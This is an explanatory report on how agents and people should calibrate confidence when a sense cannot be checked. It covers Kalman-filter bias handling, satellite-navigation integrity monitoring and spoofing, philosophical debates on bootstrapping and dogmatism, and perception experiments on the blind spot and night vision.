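### Allowing for a bias that no test can find

An agent that cannot detect or measure a bias can still include it in its stated uncertainty. Stanley Schmidt developed a version of the Kalman filter for this in the 1960s. The Schmidt–Kalman filter tracks the variance of the bias and how the bias correlates with the error in the estimate, and uses both to compute the gain and the stated variance, without estimating the bias itself.

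For the badly mounted laser, a filter that ignores the mounting error computes a variance of 0.01 cm² after 100 readings instead of the correct 1.01 cm², and its 95% intervals contain the true distance only about 15% of the time. The Schmidt–Kalman filter correctly computes variances of 2 cm² after the first reading, 1.5 cm² after the second and 1.01 cm² after the hundredth.

An engineer could instead have the filter estimate the bias along with the distance, but that takes more computation. It also risks the mistake that the extended Kalman filter makes with a robot's heading, which is to treat something unobservable as if it had been measured. The Schmidt–Kalman filter avoids this because it never reduces the bias's variance, but the engineer has to supply that variance. If the laser is 10 cm out of place and the filter assumes a standard deviation of 1 cm, the robot will still be confident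 in a wrong distance.

### Certified confidence in satellite navigation

Aviation has the most developed practice of guaranteeing a limit on a sensor's error. Its method for satellite navigation, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), dates from the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*.

A receiver measures its distance from each satellite, and an error in its own clock affects all the distances equally, so it must solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the clock error. With four satellites, as with one altimeter, it cannot detect a wrong measurement, because it can always find a position that fits all four exactly. A fifth satellite, like a second altimeter, can reveal that a measurement is wrong but not which one. With a sixth, as with a third altimeter, the receiver can identify the faulty measurement by leaving out each satellite in turn to see which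 omission makes the other five agree. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) gives these satellite counts for a single constellation such as GPS.

A pilot also needs to know how wrong the position could be when no alarm has sounded. Engineers list hypotheses about faults, starting with "no fault" and continuing with each satellite or group of satellites that might fail, and give each a prior probability. Joerger and Pervan state the requirement as

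sum over hypotheses of P(error above alert limit and no alarm, given the hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ≤ permitted risk − P(faults not monitored).

The alert limit is the error at which the situation becomes hazardous. The left-hand side, called the integrity risk, is the probability of hazardously misleading information.

Nobody knows how large a fault will be, so the calculation assumes the worst size for each hypothesis. The worst size is a medium one, as the example of the three altimeters shows. Suppose an aircraft uses the average of their readings, the alert limit is 3 metres, and an alarm goes off if leaving out any one altimeter changes the average by more than 1.35 metres. Working altimeters then cause a false alarm in at most 3 checks out of 1,000.

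| Error in one altimeter | Chance that the average is off by more than 3 m | Chance of no alarm | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.03% | 80% | 0.02% |
| 5.5 m | 2.2% | 12% | 0.25% |
| 9 m | 50% | 0.003% | 0.001% |

A fault does little harm if it is small and sets off the alarm if it is large. If each altimeter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the integrity risk is at most about 3 × 0.001 × 0.0025, or 8 in a million.

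The protection level reverses this calculation by giving the smallest error bound that satisfies the permitted risk. If the permitted risk were 1 in 100,000, the altimeters' protection level would be just under 3 metres. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the aircraft can't rely on satellite navigation for that procedure. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the permitted risk at 1 in 10 million per hour for en-route flight and 2 in 10 million for an approach with vertical guidance.

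Checking such a rate by counting errors would take tens of millions of approaches. Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, instead aim to prove mathematically that the receiver meets the requirement, and accept some steps that may look overly conservative. The resulting bounds are much wider than typical errors. In worldwide simulations with GPS alone, *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) found that the standard method's 99.5th-percentile vertical protection level was above 50 metres in most locations. A test designed for errors with frequent extremes brought it below 45 metres.

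Using several constellations puts 25 to 35 satellites in view. Having more satellites makes each fault easier to detect but also raises the chance that at least one satellite is faulty. A receiver can exclude the satellite it identifies as faulty and continue the approach, but it may exclude the wrong one. Joerger and Pervan include that possibility in the integrity risk.

The original RAIM assumed at most one fault at a time. *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability* describes how a wrong value for the Earth's orientation violates this assumption by making the errors of all the satellites mutually consistent. The receiver's calculated position shifts, but the residuals don't reveal it. Advanced RAIM therefore includes the hypothesis that a whole constellation is wrong, which a receiver can test against another constellation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) monitors satellites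 to support Advanced RAIM's assumptions about faults, and its *2023 Q2 araim report* treats common-cause faults separately from single-satellite ones.

### Jamming and spoofing

Radio interference can affect every satellite signal at once. Jamming drowns out the signals, leaving the receiver with missing or degraded input, so it usually loses its position and the crew notices. Spoofing gives the receiver faulty input by replacing the real signals with counterfeit ones, which make it compute a false position.

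Aircraft crews can often cope with the loss of a sensor if they know about it. In November 2026, a GPS disruption affected about 50 aircraft over the Netherlands for some 20 minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Air traffic control considered jamming the likely cause. Seven flights bound for Schiphol reported problems and landed safely using other systems.

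Spoofing is harder to detect because, as a Honeywell director told NBAA, a US business aviation association, it affects everything the receiver measures in a consistent way. RAIM checks for inconsistency, so it may miss the spoofing. Space Tech's *FAA's GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) quotes an FAA warning that counterfeit signals may be cleaner than real ones, so the receiver's stated uncertainty may not "balloon" as it does during jamming.

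When a spoofer captures only part of a receiver, the effects look much like jamming, according to Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026). If it captures the whole receiver undetected, the guidance is misleading for as long as the false signals last. This difference may explain why FAA (2015) called RAIM partially effective against spoofing, since a mixture of real and false signals can be inconsistent.

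*GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation (Murphy, 2026), covers 305,510 flights by 886 aircraft between June 2024 and May 2025. GPS trouble occurred on 90,532 of these flights, or about 30%. Of the affected flights, 72% had a loss of GPS, 19% had symptoms of a position error and 9% had a wrong date or time. The position-error group includes cases where the receiver itself reported a large vertical uncertainty, so not all of these failures were silent. The aircraft were nearly all long-haul Boeing 777s, so the 30% may not apply to other fleets.

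GPS losses have also become more common, rising from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). The report doesn't show how common spoofing is, because IATA is still developing a measure for it.

Other instruments can help only if they don't depend on the same signals. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes false GPS data spreading to aircraft clocks, weather radar and ground-proximity warnings. Inertial systems track position from the aircraft's own motion, but many use GPS to correct their drift, so they may be compromised too. Space Tech quotes the FAA's warning that spoofing can have lingering effects on their position. An inertial system corrected using a false GPS position will agree with it, like a filter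 that has followed a drifting beacon.

Outside observers face the same difficulty. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, looks for jamming by checking whether many aircraft in an area broadcast a low integrity category, meaning that they report high uncertainty about their own positions. To find spoofing, it looks for jumps between reported positions that would require an impossible speed. That test would miss a false position that drifts slowly from the true one. Pilots' reports don't make up for this. They amount to only 2.6% to 8.1% of detected interference events, according to slides from ICAO (2026), although a crew may notice interference without reporting it.

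### What a guarantee has to assume

Before any of these methods can guarantee a limit on the error, engineers have to make assumptions about:

- the size of ordinary errors, including rare extremes;
- which faults can happen, and how often at most;
- which faults are independent and which affect several sensors at once;
- how many sensors can be faulty together, or how unlikely it is that more will be.

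Long records can support some of these figures, but a new sensor has no such record. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report* notes that new satellite constellations may start with higher fault rates that fall as they mature.

A list of faults may also be incomplete. Blanch and colleagues have the receiver monitor enough combinations of listed faults that the rest are improbable enough to ignore. The receiver doesn't have to add up the probabilities of the rest, because the probabilities of all combinations sum to one. But that sum covers only the listed faults, so the calculation implicitly gives any other fault a probability of zero. The list covers failures of satellites and constellations, so it omits a spoofer's transmitter. Murphy describes the cross-checks on current aircraft as "Designed for signal failures. Effectiveness unquantified for spoofing."

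A spoofer can also design a false signal to pass the test, for example by shifting the position slowly enough to keep the residuals small. Authentication makes this harder because the receiver can check for a cryptographic signature that a forger cannot produce. It doesn't stop an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay. Space Tech points out that those signals still carry valid signatures.

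## What justifies trusting a sense that cannot be checked independently?

An aircraft can check one altimeter against others, and a person can check sight against touch. But nobody can check all their senses at once, because any evidence of an error would also have to come through a sense. Philosophers therefore ask what, if anything, justifies people in believing their senses. Roughly, a belief is justified if the person has good enough reason to hold it, even if it is false. Calibration depends on how often beliefs are true, and philosophers disagree about whether justification does too.

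### The driver and the fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge works. She has no evidence about whether it works and no other way to tell how much fuel is in the tank. One day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. Therefore the gauge was right today.

She does the same every day, whatever the gauge reads. After ten days she notes that the gauge has been right every time and concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most agree that it is not a valid way to test a gauge.

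Suppose Roxanne's fuel gauge has five marks, and a broken gauge would point to one of them at random each day. If she could measure the fuel with a dipstick, a working gauge would match it every day and a broken one about one day in five. By Bayes' rule, ten matches in a row would multiply the odds that the gauge works by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. Without a dipstick, her belief about the fuel level comes from the gauge, so it always agrees with the gauge. If a broken gauge would produce the same readings as often as a working one, the odds do not change, however many readings she takes.

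Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, which Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* defines as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge is in fact reliable, so her beliefs about the fuel count as justified. Her eyesight, her logic and her habit of generalising from many cases are also reliable, so a reliabilist seems forced to accept her conclusion.

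Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends to any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before a person knows that the source is reliable. He called it the problem of easy knowledge, and one version needs no track record. In that version, a table looks red, so I conclude that it is red. From that I infer that it isn't a white table under a red light, even though I haven't looked at the lamp.

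Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Some reject step 2 and say that she isn't entitled to believe the tank is full until she has reason to trust the gauge. David Barnett also objects to her use of the gauge, but mainly because he thinks nobody is entitled to rely on a questionable source about anything. In his view, using the gauge to confirm its own reliability is just one example of this mistake.

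Others let Roxanne believe that the tank is full but reject the final generalisation. Jonathan Weisberg would ban this type of reasoning altogether, while *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that a milder restriction is enough. Cohen's own solutions also have drawbacks. According to *Easy knowledge* (2005), they require either restricting the principle that people know a claim if they know it follows from other things they know, or denying that Roxanne can combine what she knows about the tank with what she knows about herself. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* keeps reliabilism but tries to block the inference by adding a condition on how a person's methods fit together.

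William Alston accepted reasoning of this kind for perception as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that if perceptual beliefs can be justified before anyone has shown that perception is reliable, people can use those beliefs to build a track record for perception. But a person who trusted a crystal ball could build an equally spotless record for it. Alston could reply that the crystal ball's predictions were never justified, but the person who trusts it has no way to know that.

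### Dogmatism and conservatism

The dispute over step 2 becomes harder when the source is eyesight. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, defends a view he calls dogmatism. On this view, when it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, you thereby have some justification for believing that there is one. This justification doesn't rest on your justification for believing anything else, so you don't first need evidence that your eyes work. It is defeasible, so you can lose it if you learn, for example, that someone has drugged you.

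Conservatives hold that you need justification for trusting your eyes before what you see can justify a belief. In everyday life they and dogmatists usually agree about what people are justified in believing, because most people have plenty of evidence that their eyes work and none that they don't. They disagree about someone who has no evidence either way. Dogmatists think she can justifiably believe what she sees, while conservatives think she first needs some justification for trusting her eyes.

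A dogmatist need not trust a fuel gauge. Pryor says that a driver's justification for believing she is out of fuel rests on her justification for believing that the gauge reads "E". Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* makes the same point about a laptop's battery indicator and adds that the user also relies on knowing what the indicator is for. A dogmatist can therefore reject Roxanne's step 2 and still face the same problem with colour vision, in the reasoning "this card looks red, so it is red, so my eyes were right".

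Pryor finds dogmatism the natural view, because an experience of hands seems to justify believing in hands straightforwardly and immediately. The view also gives him an answer to the sceptic, who argues that:

1. Any justification I have for believing that no demon is deceiving me rests partly on perception.
2. Perception can justify my beliefs only if I have independent justification for believing that no demon is deceiving me.
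3. Therefore perception justifies none of my beliefs.

Pryor grants the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. Conservatives accept the second, so they need justification that doesn't come from perception. Some say it is unlikely from the start that a demon or a dream would produce experiences as orderly as ours. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright, 2007) explores entitlement, a warrant to accept a presupposition without needing evidence for it. The obvious worry is that entitlement may amount to permission to assume what one needs.

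Moretti notes that dogmatism fits how people talk. Someone asked why she believes there is an apple on the table will answer "Because I see it", and would sound odd if she added that she has reasons to think her faculties are reliable. This is only weak evidence against conservatism, since people often leave out reasons everyone takes for granted.

### White's Bayesian argument

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that an appearance can't justify a belief unless the person has independent justification for ruling out deceptive alternatives. Moretti retells his example. While you are asleep, someone draws one of three cards at random and follows its instructions: replace your hands with perfect fakes, leave them alone, or remove them and leave the stumps. You wake up, and it looks to you as if you have hands. The argument then goes as follows:

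1. If your hands are fake, it will certainly look as if you have hands. In symbols, P(appearance given fake) = 1.
2. By Bayes' rule, P(fake given appearance) = P(fake) / P(appearance). Dividing by a number below 1 makes the result larger, so the appearance raises the probability of fakes, here from 1/3 to 1/2.
3. Your confidence that your hands are not fake therefore falls, from 2/3 to 1/2.
4. If your hands are real they are not fake, so your confidence that they are real can't be higher than your confidence that they are not fake.
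5. Your confidence after looking that your hands are real must therefore be lower than your confidence before looking that they would not be fake.

If looking at your hands leaves you justifiably confident that you have hands, you must have been even more confident beforehand that you wouldn't have fake ones. White concludes that the visual experience alone can't justify your belief that you have hands.

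The same arithmetic undermines easy knowledge about the red table. In an example from *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, the table is equally likely to be red or white, and the light is independently red with probability 1/3 and otherwise white. The table looks red unless both it and the light are white. Seeing that it looks red raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 3/4, but also raises the probability that it is a white table under red light from 1/6 to 1/4. An observer who infers that it is not a white table under red light therefore becomes more confident of something that her evidence made less likely.

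Some dogmatists respond by changing the probability theory. According to Moretti, Pryor uses credences (degrees of belief) that can add up to less than the credence in the combined possibilities, while Brian Weatherson uses ranges of probability with a different rule for updating them. *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* (Jehle and Weatherson, 2012) uses a non-classical probability theory. Martin Smith keeps the standard probabilities but has defended the view that a person can gain justification for a claim from evidence that makes it less probable.

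Nicholas Silins accepts the mathematics but disputes what it shows. He grants that you must already have justification for believing that your hands are not fake, but denies that your justification for believing you have hands rests on it. Whenever you see a hand, you also have justification for believing that you exist, but nobody thinks your belief in the hand is based on that. Moretti finds this unconvincing because White's inequality involves degrees. Your later confidence in the hand cannot exceed your earlier confidence that there are no fakes, and the most natural explanation is that the later confidence rests on the earlier.

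Moretti's own reply is that White applies Bayes' rule to the wrong evidence. White uses the belief that a hand appears to be there, but for a dogmatist the evidence is the experience itself, whose content is that a hand is there. That content is incompatible with the hand being fake, so the experience could make a fake less likely even though the belief about the experience makes one more likely. White had anticipated this reply. He argued that if someone who notices how things appear should become less confident that the hand isn't fake, so should someone who has the same experience without thinking about it.

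White's limit holds for calibration whichever side is right about justification. Suppose a perfect illusion of a hand occurs on 1% of all occasions. Illusions then make up at least 1% of the occasions on which an agent seems to see a hand, so an agent whose confidence that the hand is real averages more than 99% on those occasions is overconfident. This is true whether or not the agent thinks about its experiences. Silins's kind of dogmatist can accept this, because his claim is about what justification rests on, not how high confidence may go.

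### The deceived agent

Suppose a demon gives someone exactly the experiences you are having, but all of hers are false. She believes what she seems to see, as you do, and has no more reason for doubt than you do. Are her beliefs as justified as yours?

Most philosophers feel some pull towards saying that the victim of a deceiving demon can have justified perceptual beliefs, and Pryor remarks that she can be justified in believing that no demon is deceiving her. But her perception is completely unreliable, so simple reliabilism implies that none of her perceptual beliefs are justified. Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised this objection in the 1980s, and it became known as the new evil demon problem to distinguish it from Descartes's question of whether anyone can know that there is no demon. Many reliabilists add a clause about doubt, and the version in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic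 Circularity* also requires that the believer has no defeaters, meaning reasons to give up the belief. The victim meets this requirement, but her perceptual beliefs still count as unjustified because her perception is unreliable.

Alvin Goldman, who gave reliabilism its classic form in 1979, tried several answers. One was to judge a process by how reliable it is in "normal worlds", which fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Eyesight is reliable in those worlds, so the victim's beliefs count as justified. But if our general beliefs were mistaken, a process that is useless in the actual world could be reliable in normal worlds and so justify beliefs. Goldman later distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which the victim has because she can't be blamed for using an unreliable process.

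Timothy Williamson thinks that the victim has at most an excuse. The objection assumes that you and she have the same evidence because things appear the same to both of you. In *Knowledge First*, Williamson argues that the idea that people are fully acquainted with appearances has no basis in psychology. He finds it far more natural to say that he is acquainted with the objects in front of him. If your evidence includes the hand itself, you have better evidence than the victim, even though she can't tell that hers is worse.

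Two robots both assume that their obstacle detectors are sound, but one detector sticks. When its detector fires, each robot applies Bayes' rule correctly and gives an obstacle a probability of 0.50, but the right figure for the robot with the sticking detector is 0.27. People disagree about whether the robots are equally justified because some are judging how well the robots handle their readings, while others are judging how well their methods work in the world. Calibration depends on how well the methods work, so a person can be badly calibrated without being at fault.

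### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Sometimes the senses are fine and the doubt is about the reasoning that follows. Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) discusses Adam Elga's example of a pilot on the way to Hawaii who correctly calculates, from conclusive evidence, that she has enough fuel. Ground control then warns her that her altitude puts her at great risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) notes that people with hypoxia also feel perfectly clear-headed.

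The warning is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about her own reasoning or about what her other evidence supports. It contains no information about the fuel, and someone on the ground looking at the same dials could ignore it. But she would be reckless to fly on as if nothing had happened.

Some philosophers say a pilot whose reasoning may be impaired should stay confident that she has enough fuel, because her evidence still shows that she does. Others, known as level-splitters, agree but add that she should doubt whether her evidence supports that conclusion. Sophie Horowitz objects that this would permit bootstrapping. After many such flights, the pilot could count each of her conclusions as correct, observe that she had a perfect record and decide that her reasoning had never been impaired.

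Calibrationists say that a pilot's confidence in her judgment should equal her expected reliability. If pilots in her situation are right 60% of the time, she should be 60% confident. White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) examines, without endorsing, the underlying idea that we should regard the outputs of our own faculties as an outsider would, like readings from an instrument of known reliability. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) applies similar reasoning to disagreements and concludes that we should give the opinion of someone we consider our equal the same weight as our own.

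The rule needs a second principle, which philosophers call Independence. Schoenfield imagines a cocky pilot who grants that pilots at this altitude may be wrong half the time. He argues that his calculation shows there is enough fuel, and that is the answer he gave, so he must be right this time. To block this reply, calibrationists say he must estimate his reliability without relying on that reasoning. How much he must set aside is hard to specify. If he had to set aside everything that hypoxia might have affected, he might have nothing left to judge his reliability by.

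Calibrationists also have to allow for the prior. Schoenfield's later paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the formula for an instrument that is right with probability r whichever answer is true. If the prior probability of enough fuel is p, then after a reading of "enough" it should be

p × r / ( p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r) ).

If r is 0.5, this equals p. A pilot who was 80% confident before she looked at the gauges should therefore return to 80% rather than drop to 50%. If r is 0.6, her confidence should be 86%. The simple rule gives the right answer only when the prior was 50%.

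### Calibrating to a judgment or to the evidence

Schoenfield's main objection concerns what the pilot should be 60% confident of. Suppose that pilots with hypoxia are right 60% of the time, and that this pilot judges that she has enough fuel when her evidence shows that she doesn't. She should be 60% confident that she has enough if she calibrates to her judgment, but 60% confident that she doesn't if she calibrates to what her evidence supports.

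Schoenfield argues that calibrating to one's judgment makes it too easy to be rational. Someone could reason terribly, match her confidence to her expected reliability and count as fully rational, whatever her evidence was. Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz avoid this by defending the other version, which, according to David Christensen, they call "Evidential Calibration". Schoenfield considers that version unmotivated, since it is odd to require the pilot's confidence to follow what her evidence supports when she may be unable to tell what that is.

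The frequencies favour calibrating to the pilot's judgment rather than to what the evidence supports. Such pilots' answers are true 60% of the time, so pilots who put 60% confidence in their own answers are calibrated. In this example the evidence always settles the question, so a pilot who put 60% confidence in whatever it supported would be right every time and underconfident by 40 points. A pilot who could reliably identify what the evidence supported would not need to lower her confidence. But good calibration doesn't answer Schoenfield's complaint, because putting 60% confidence in a bad calculation doesn't correct the calculation.

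Limited eyesight causes trouble for a related proposal, that people should be as confident as they think it is rational to be. Williamson imagines someone looking at a clock that has a minute hand but no marks. Suppose the hand is at 20 minutes, and the rational response is to be 50% confident of 20 and 25% confident of each neighbouring minute. If the hand were at 19 or 21, the rational confidence in 20 would be 25%. The viewer can work this out, so her average estimate of the rational confidence in 20 is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25%, or 37.5%. She should therefore be 50% confident of 20, which is more than the proposal allows. Some philosophers deny that a rational person could be so unsure of her own evidence, while others take the case as a reason to focus on reliability.

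A further objection is that Bayesian updating can handle a faulty sense but not the pilot's case. Suppose a wall looks red to you, and you then learn that your colour vision is no better than chance. Before looking, you could have estimated how likely the wall was to be red if it looked red, and how likely if it looked red and your colour vision was faulty. Once you learn of the fault, you use the second estimate. But an ideal reasoner in the pilot's position would have worked out before take-off what every possible gauge reading implies about the fuel. Running short of oxygen later doesn't change what the readings imply, so by Bayes' rule she should ignore the warning.

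Schoenfield doubts that we can repair this by treating an ideal reasoner's views about her evidence as instrument readings. If the gauges support a conclusion only once her judgment about them is counted as a reading, it is unclear what she was judging when she concluded that they support it. Schoenfield instead suggests a model for ordinary people. Because they haven't worked everything out in advance, they can treat the result of their own reflection as a reading, and discount it when they learn that they were in no state to reflect.

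### Whether experience comes with a degree of confidence

Calibrationists assume that people can adjust their confidence after they perceive something. John Morrison, in *Perceptual Confidence* (2016), argues that experience itself assigns degrees of confidence. Someone who watches a friend approach from far away becomes steadily more confident of who it is. On Morrison's view, the visual experience at first assigns low confidence that the person is the friend and later assigns high confidence, and the viewer's belief normally changes to match.

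In *Precision, not confidence, describes the uncertainty of perceptual experience* (2017), Rachel Denison argues that experience can be imprecise without carrying confidence. A pole in fog may look tilted by somewhere between 10 and 20 degrees without any angle in that range looking more likely than another. On her experience-based account, confidence comes in when the viewer makes a judgment. Jessie Munton, in *Visual Confidences and Direct Perceptual Justification* (2016), connects perceptual confidence to dogmatism, the view that experience can justify a belief directly. If it does, something has to determine how strongly, and a clear view should justify more than a glimpse. Alex Byrne, in *Perception and Probability* (2022), agrees with Denison that perception isn't probabilistic but concludes, more radically, that philosophers should give up credences altogether.

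It is hard to tell from people's reports whether their confidence is part of the experience itself or estimated from it. A viewer who works out from an imprecise view that she is 70% sure would give the same report as one whose experience already included that figure.

Morrison and Denison disagree about where confidence comes from, which affects where miscalibration begins. If Morrison is right, the visual system supplies a degree of confidence with what it shows, much as a sonar might send a variance with each reading. A person can then inherit overconfidence from her visual system and may have to override it. If Denison is right, the person supplies the confidence, and she could correct it by learning more about when her eyes are unreliable. The difference would show up where the visual system fills in a gap such as the blind spot, because on Morrison's view the filled-in part could come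 with its own level of confidence, too high or too low.

No one can learn from a visual appearance alone how often such appearances are perfect illusions, because a perfect illusion looks the same as accurate perception. Any estimate of how often they occur has to come from a prior, which evolution and learning may have built into the visual system or which a person may hold as a belief about her eyes.

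## Does human confidence track the gaps in human senses?

Experimenters know what they have given people to see, hear and touch, so they can check whether people trust a sense less when it provides less information.

### Combining sight and touch

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had four people judge the height of a simulated bar, about 55 mm tall, by looking at it, gripping it between finger and thumb, or doing both. Motorised devices simulated the feel of the bar, and a three-dimensional pattern of dots displayed it. Scattering the dots in depth made the visual information less reliable.

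Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. People could reliably tell two bars apart by touch when their heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of 4% with clean dots and 20% with the noisiest. The precision-weighting rule for a robot's sonar and laser therefore predicts that sight should get a weight of 0.82 with clean dots and 0.15 with the noisiest.

To measure the actual weights, the researchers secretly made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. Suppose a bar looks 58 mm tall but feels 52 mm tall, and people judge it equal to an ordinary bar of 57 mm. Their judgment is five sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen one, so sight has a weight of 0.83. Sight's measured weight fell as noise increased, much as the rule predicts, and judgments that used both senses were also about as precise as predicted. The noise changed at random from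 trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the second that each bar was present.

Later results are mixed. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, 30 people judged weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better sense alone, but less precisely than the rule predicts. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* reports that 34 people optimally combined skin contact and finger position to judge the size of discs. *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues* challenges the assumption that the visual system has access to the reliability of each depth cue.

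Some evidence that people combine their senses also depends on what researchers compare. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* warns against comparing a group's average performance using both senses with its average using each sense alone. Suppose one person's errors have a standard deviation of 1 by sight and 3 by touch, and another's are the reverse. The group average is 2 for each sense. If both people simply use their better sense when they have both, the average falls to 1, which looks like combination even though neither person combined the two senses.

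Weighting a sense well is also different from reporting confidence well. Ernst and Banks did not ask participants to rate their confidence, and they noted that the brain could get the weights right without calculating variance. Neurons that respond to different heights might produce a sharp peak of activity when vision is clear and a broad one when it is noisy. Multiplying that pattern by the pattern from touch would pull the estimate towards the sharper peak.

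Studies that ask for confidence find that it tracks some conflicts between the senses. Meijer and Noppeney (2023), in *Metacognition in the audiovisual McGurk illusion*, found that people identified syllables more accurately and more confidently from matching sound and lip movements than from either alone. *Metacognitive awareness in the sound-induced flash illusion* used beeps to change how many flashes people saw. People were less confident in an illusory count than in the same count when beeps and flashes matched. But when they did not match, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

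### Trusting the blind spot

Each eye has a blind spot, typically 4 to 5 degrees across, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light receptors. Even with one eye closed, people don't see a hole there, because the brain fills in the area to match what surrounds it.

In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) tested whether people trust the filled-in part less. Participants looked at a central cross while a striped disc appeared on each side, and glasses showed each disc to one eye only. Some discs had a small patch in the middle with stripes running the other way, and participants had to choose the disc without a patch. In the critical trials, both discs looked unbroken, but the middle of one fell in a blind spot, while the other was fully visible at the same distance from the cross.

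The fully visible disc is the better choice, because only the disc in the blind spot could be hiding a patch. If a tenth of all discs had patches, the disc in the blind spot would still have a 10% chance of having one, since it looks unbroken either way. But when Ehinger and colleagues pooled the four experiments that used this task, they found that people were 13.8% more likely to choose the disc in the blind spot (95% interval: 10.8% to 16.8%). Inattention doesn't explain this, because people in the first experiment answered correctly 98.8% of the time when a patch was visible.

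The team ran five experiments to test possible explanations. A negative figure in the table means people avoided the disc in the blind spot.

| Experiment | People | Preference at the blind spot | Preference at comparison positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic test | 24 | 15.0% | none tested |
| 2. Comparison with positions above the blind spot | 27 | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| 3. Comparison with positions on either side of it | 24 | 13.2% | 2.9% and 4.8% |
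| 4. Choose the disc with a patch | 25 | −7.7% | none tested |
| 5. As 2, but with no visible patches on the blind spot's side of the eye's view | 24 | 14.5% | 5.8% |

The blind spot lies in the outer half of each eye's view, where vision is somewhat better than at the same distance on the nose side. This difference could explain the smaller preferences at the comparison positions, but not the larger one at the blind spot. People avoided the disc in the blind spot when the task was to find a patch, so they did not simply like choosing it.

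People might instead have learned that discs in that position never seem to have patches. If so, the fifth experiment should have found an equal preference at the outer comparison positions, where people never saw a patch either. The preference there was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Ehinger and colleagues tentatively suggest two other explanations. The retina around the blind spot may send stronger signals that make the filled-in disc stand out. Or the brain may predict what is in the blind spot and, because no input contradicts the prediction, treat it as unusually free of noise.

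The preference implies that some part of the visual system distinguishes the two discs, even though they look the same. Participants also knew they had blind spots, because they had repeatedly located them for the experiment, but this knowledge did not lead them to distrust the disc affected by the blind spot.

The results come from 100 of the 175 people who took part. Another 56 failed a screening test, often by reporting patches that weren't there, so the findings apply to people who can do the task reliably. The experiment measured which disc people chose, not how confident they said they were. A slight difference can decide a choice between two discs that look equally good, so the preference doesn't show how overconfident people were. It also doesn't show whether the confidence is part of the experience itself, as Morrison holds.

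People don't seem to check the blind spot either. In *Eye movements do not preferentially test inferences in the blind spot* (Baykan and Schütz, 2025), 31 people searched for a small striped target in one of two noisy patches, sometimes with only one eye receiving the image. When the target was hidden in that eye's blind spot, people looked towards it first only 50% of the time. They identified its tilt correctly on 96% of trials when they looked towards it, but on only 59% when they looked the other way. In a second experiment with 29 people, the hidden targets stayed on the same side for a whole block of trials, and people looked towards them first 69% of the time. People can therefore learn to search a gap they don't see, if it is predictable and looking there reveals what they missed.

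### Night vision

The eye's colour-sensitive receptors, called cones, need a fair amount of light. In very dim light people depend on other receptors, called rods, but the centre of the retina has none, so a second blind area appears in the middle of the view. The brain fills in this area too.

Gloriani and Schütz (2019), in *Humans Trust Central Vision More Than Peripheral Vision Even in the Dark*, showed 22 people two striped discs, one after the other, and asked half of them which was unbroken and the other half which was broken. In the dark, people told broken discs from unbroken ones 57% of the time in central vision, close to guessing, but 97% of the time 8 degrees to the side. Yet when a broken disc appeared in the centre and an unbroken one at 8 degrees, they took the central disc to be the unbroken one 68% of the time.

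Men and Schütz (2026), in *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, had people judge two discs, one in the centre of their vision and one at the side, and say which judgment they were surer of. Of the 27 people recruited, 18 remained after exclusions. With discs that only their rods could detect, they were right 54% of the time in the centre and 92% at the side, so they should nearly always have been surer of the judgment at the side. They chose that judgment only 31% to 38% of the time when the disc at the side was unbroken, and had no clear preference when it was broken. The results were similar in near-darkness and in brighter, twilight-like conditions, although natural twilight stimulates rods and cones together.

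These results may reflect a general habit of trusting central vision. Gloriani and Schütz found that people preferred the central disc even more strongly in bright light, when central vision is best. When both discs were unbroken, people chose the central one over the one at 8 degrees 91% of the time in the light and 78% in the dark. *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* reports that people trust central vision more even when they perform equally well with peripheral vision.

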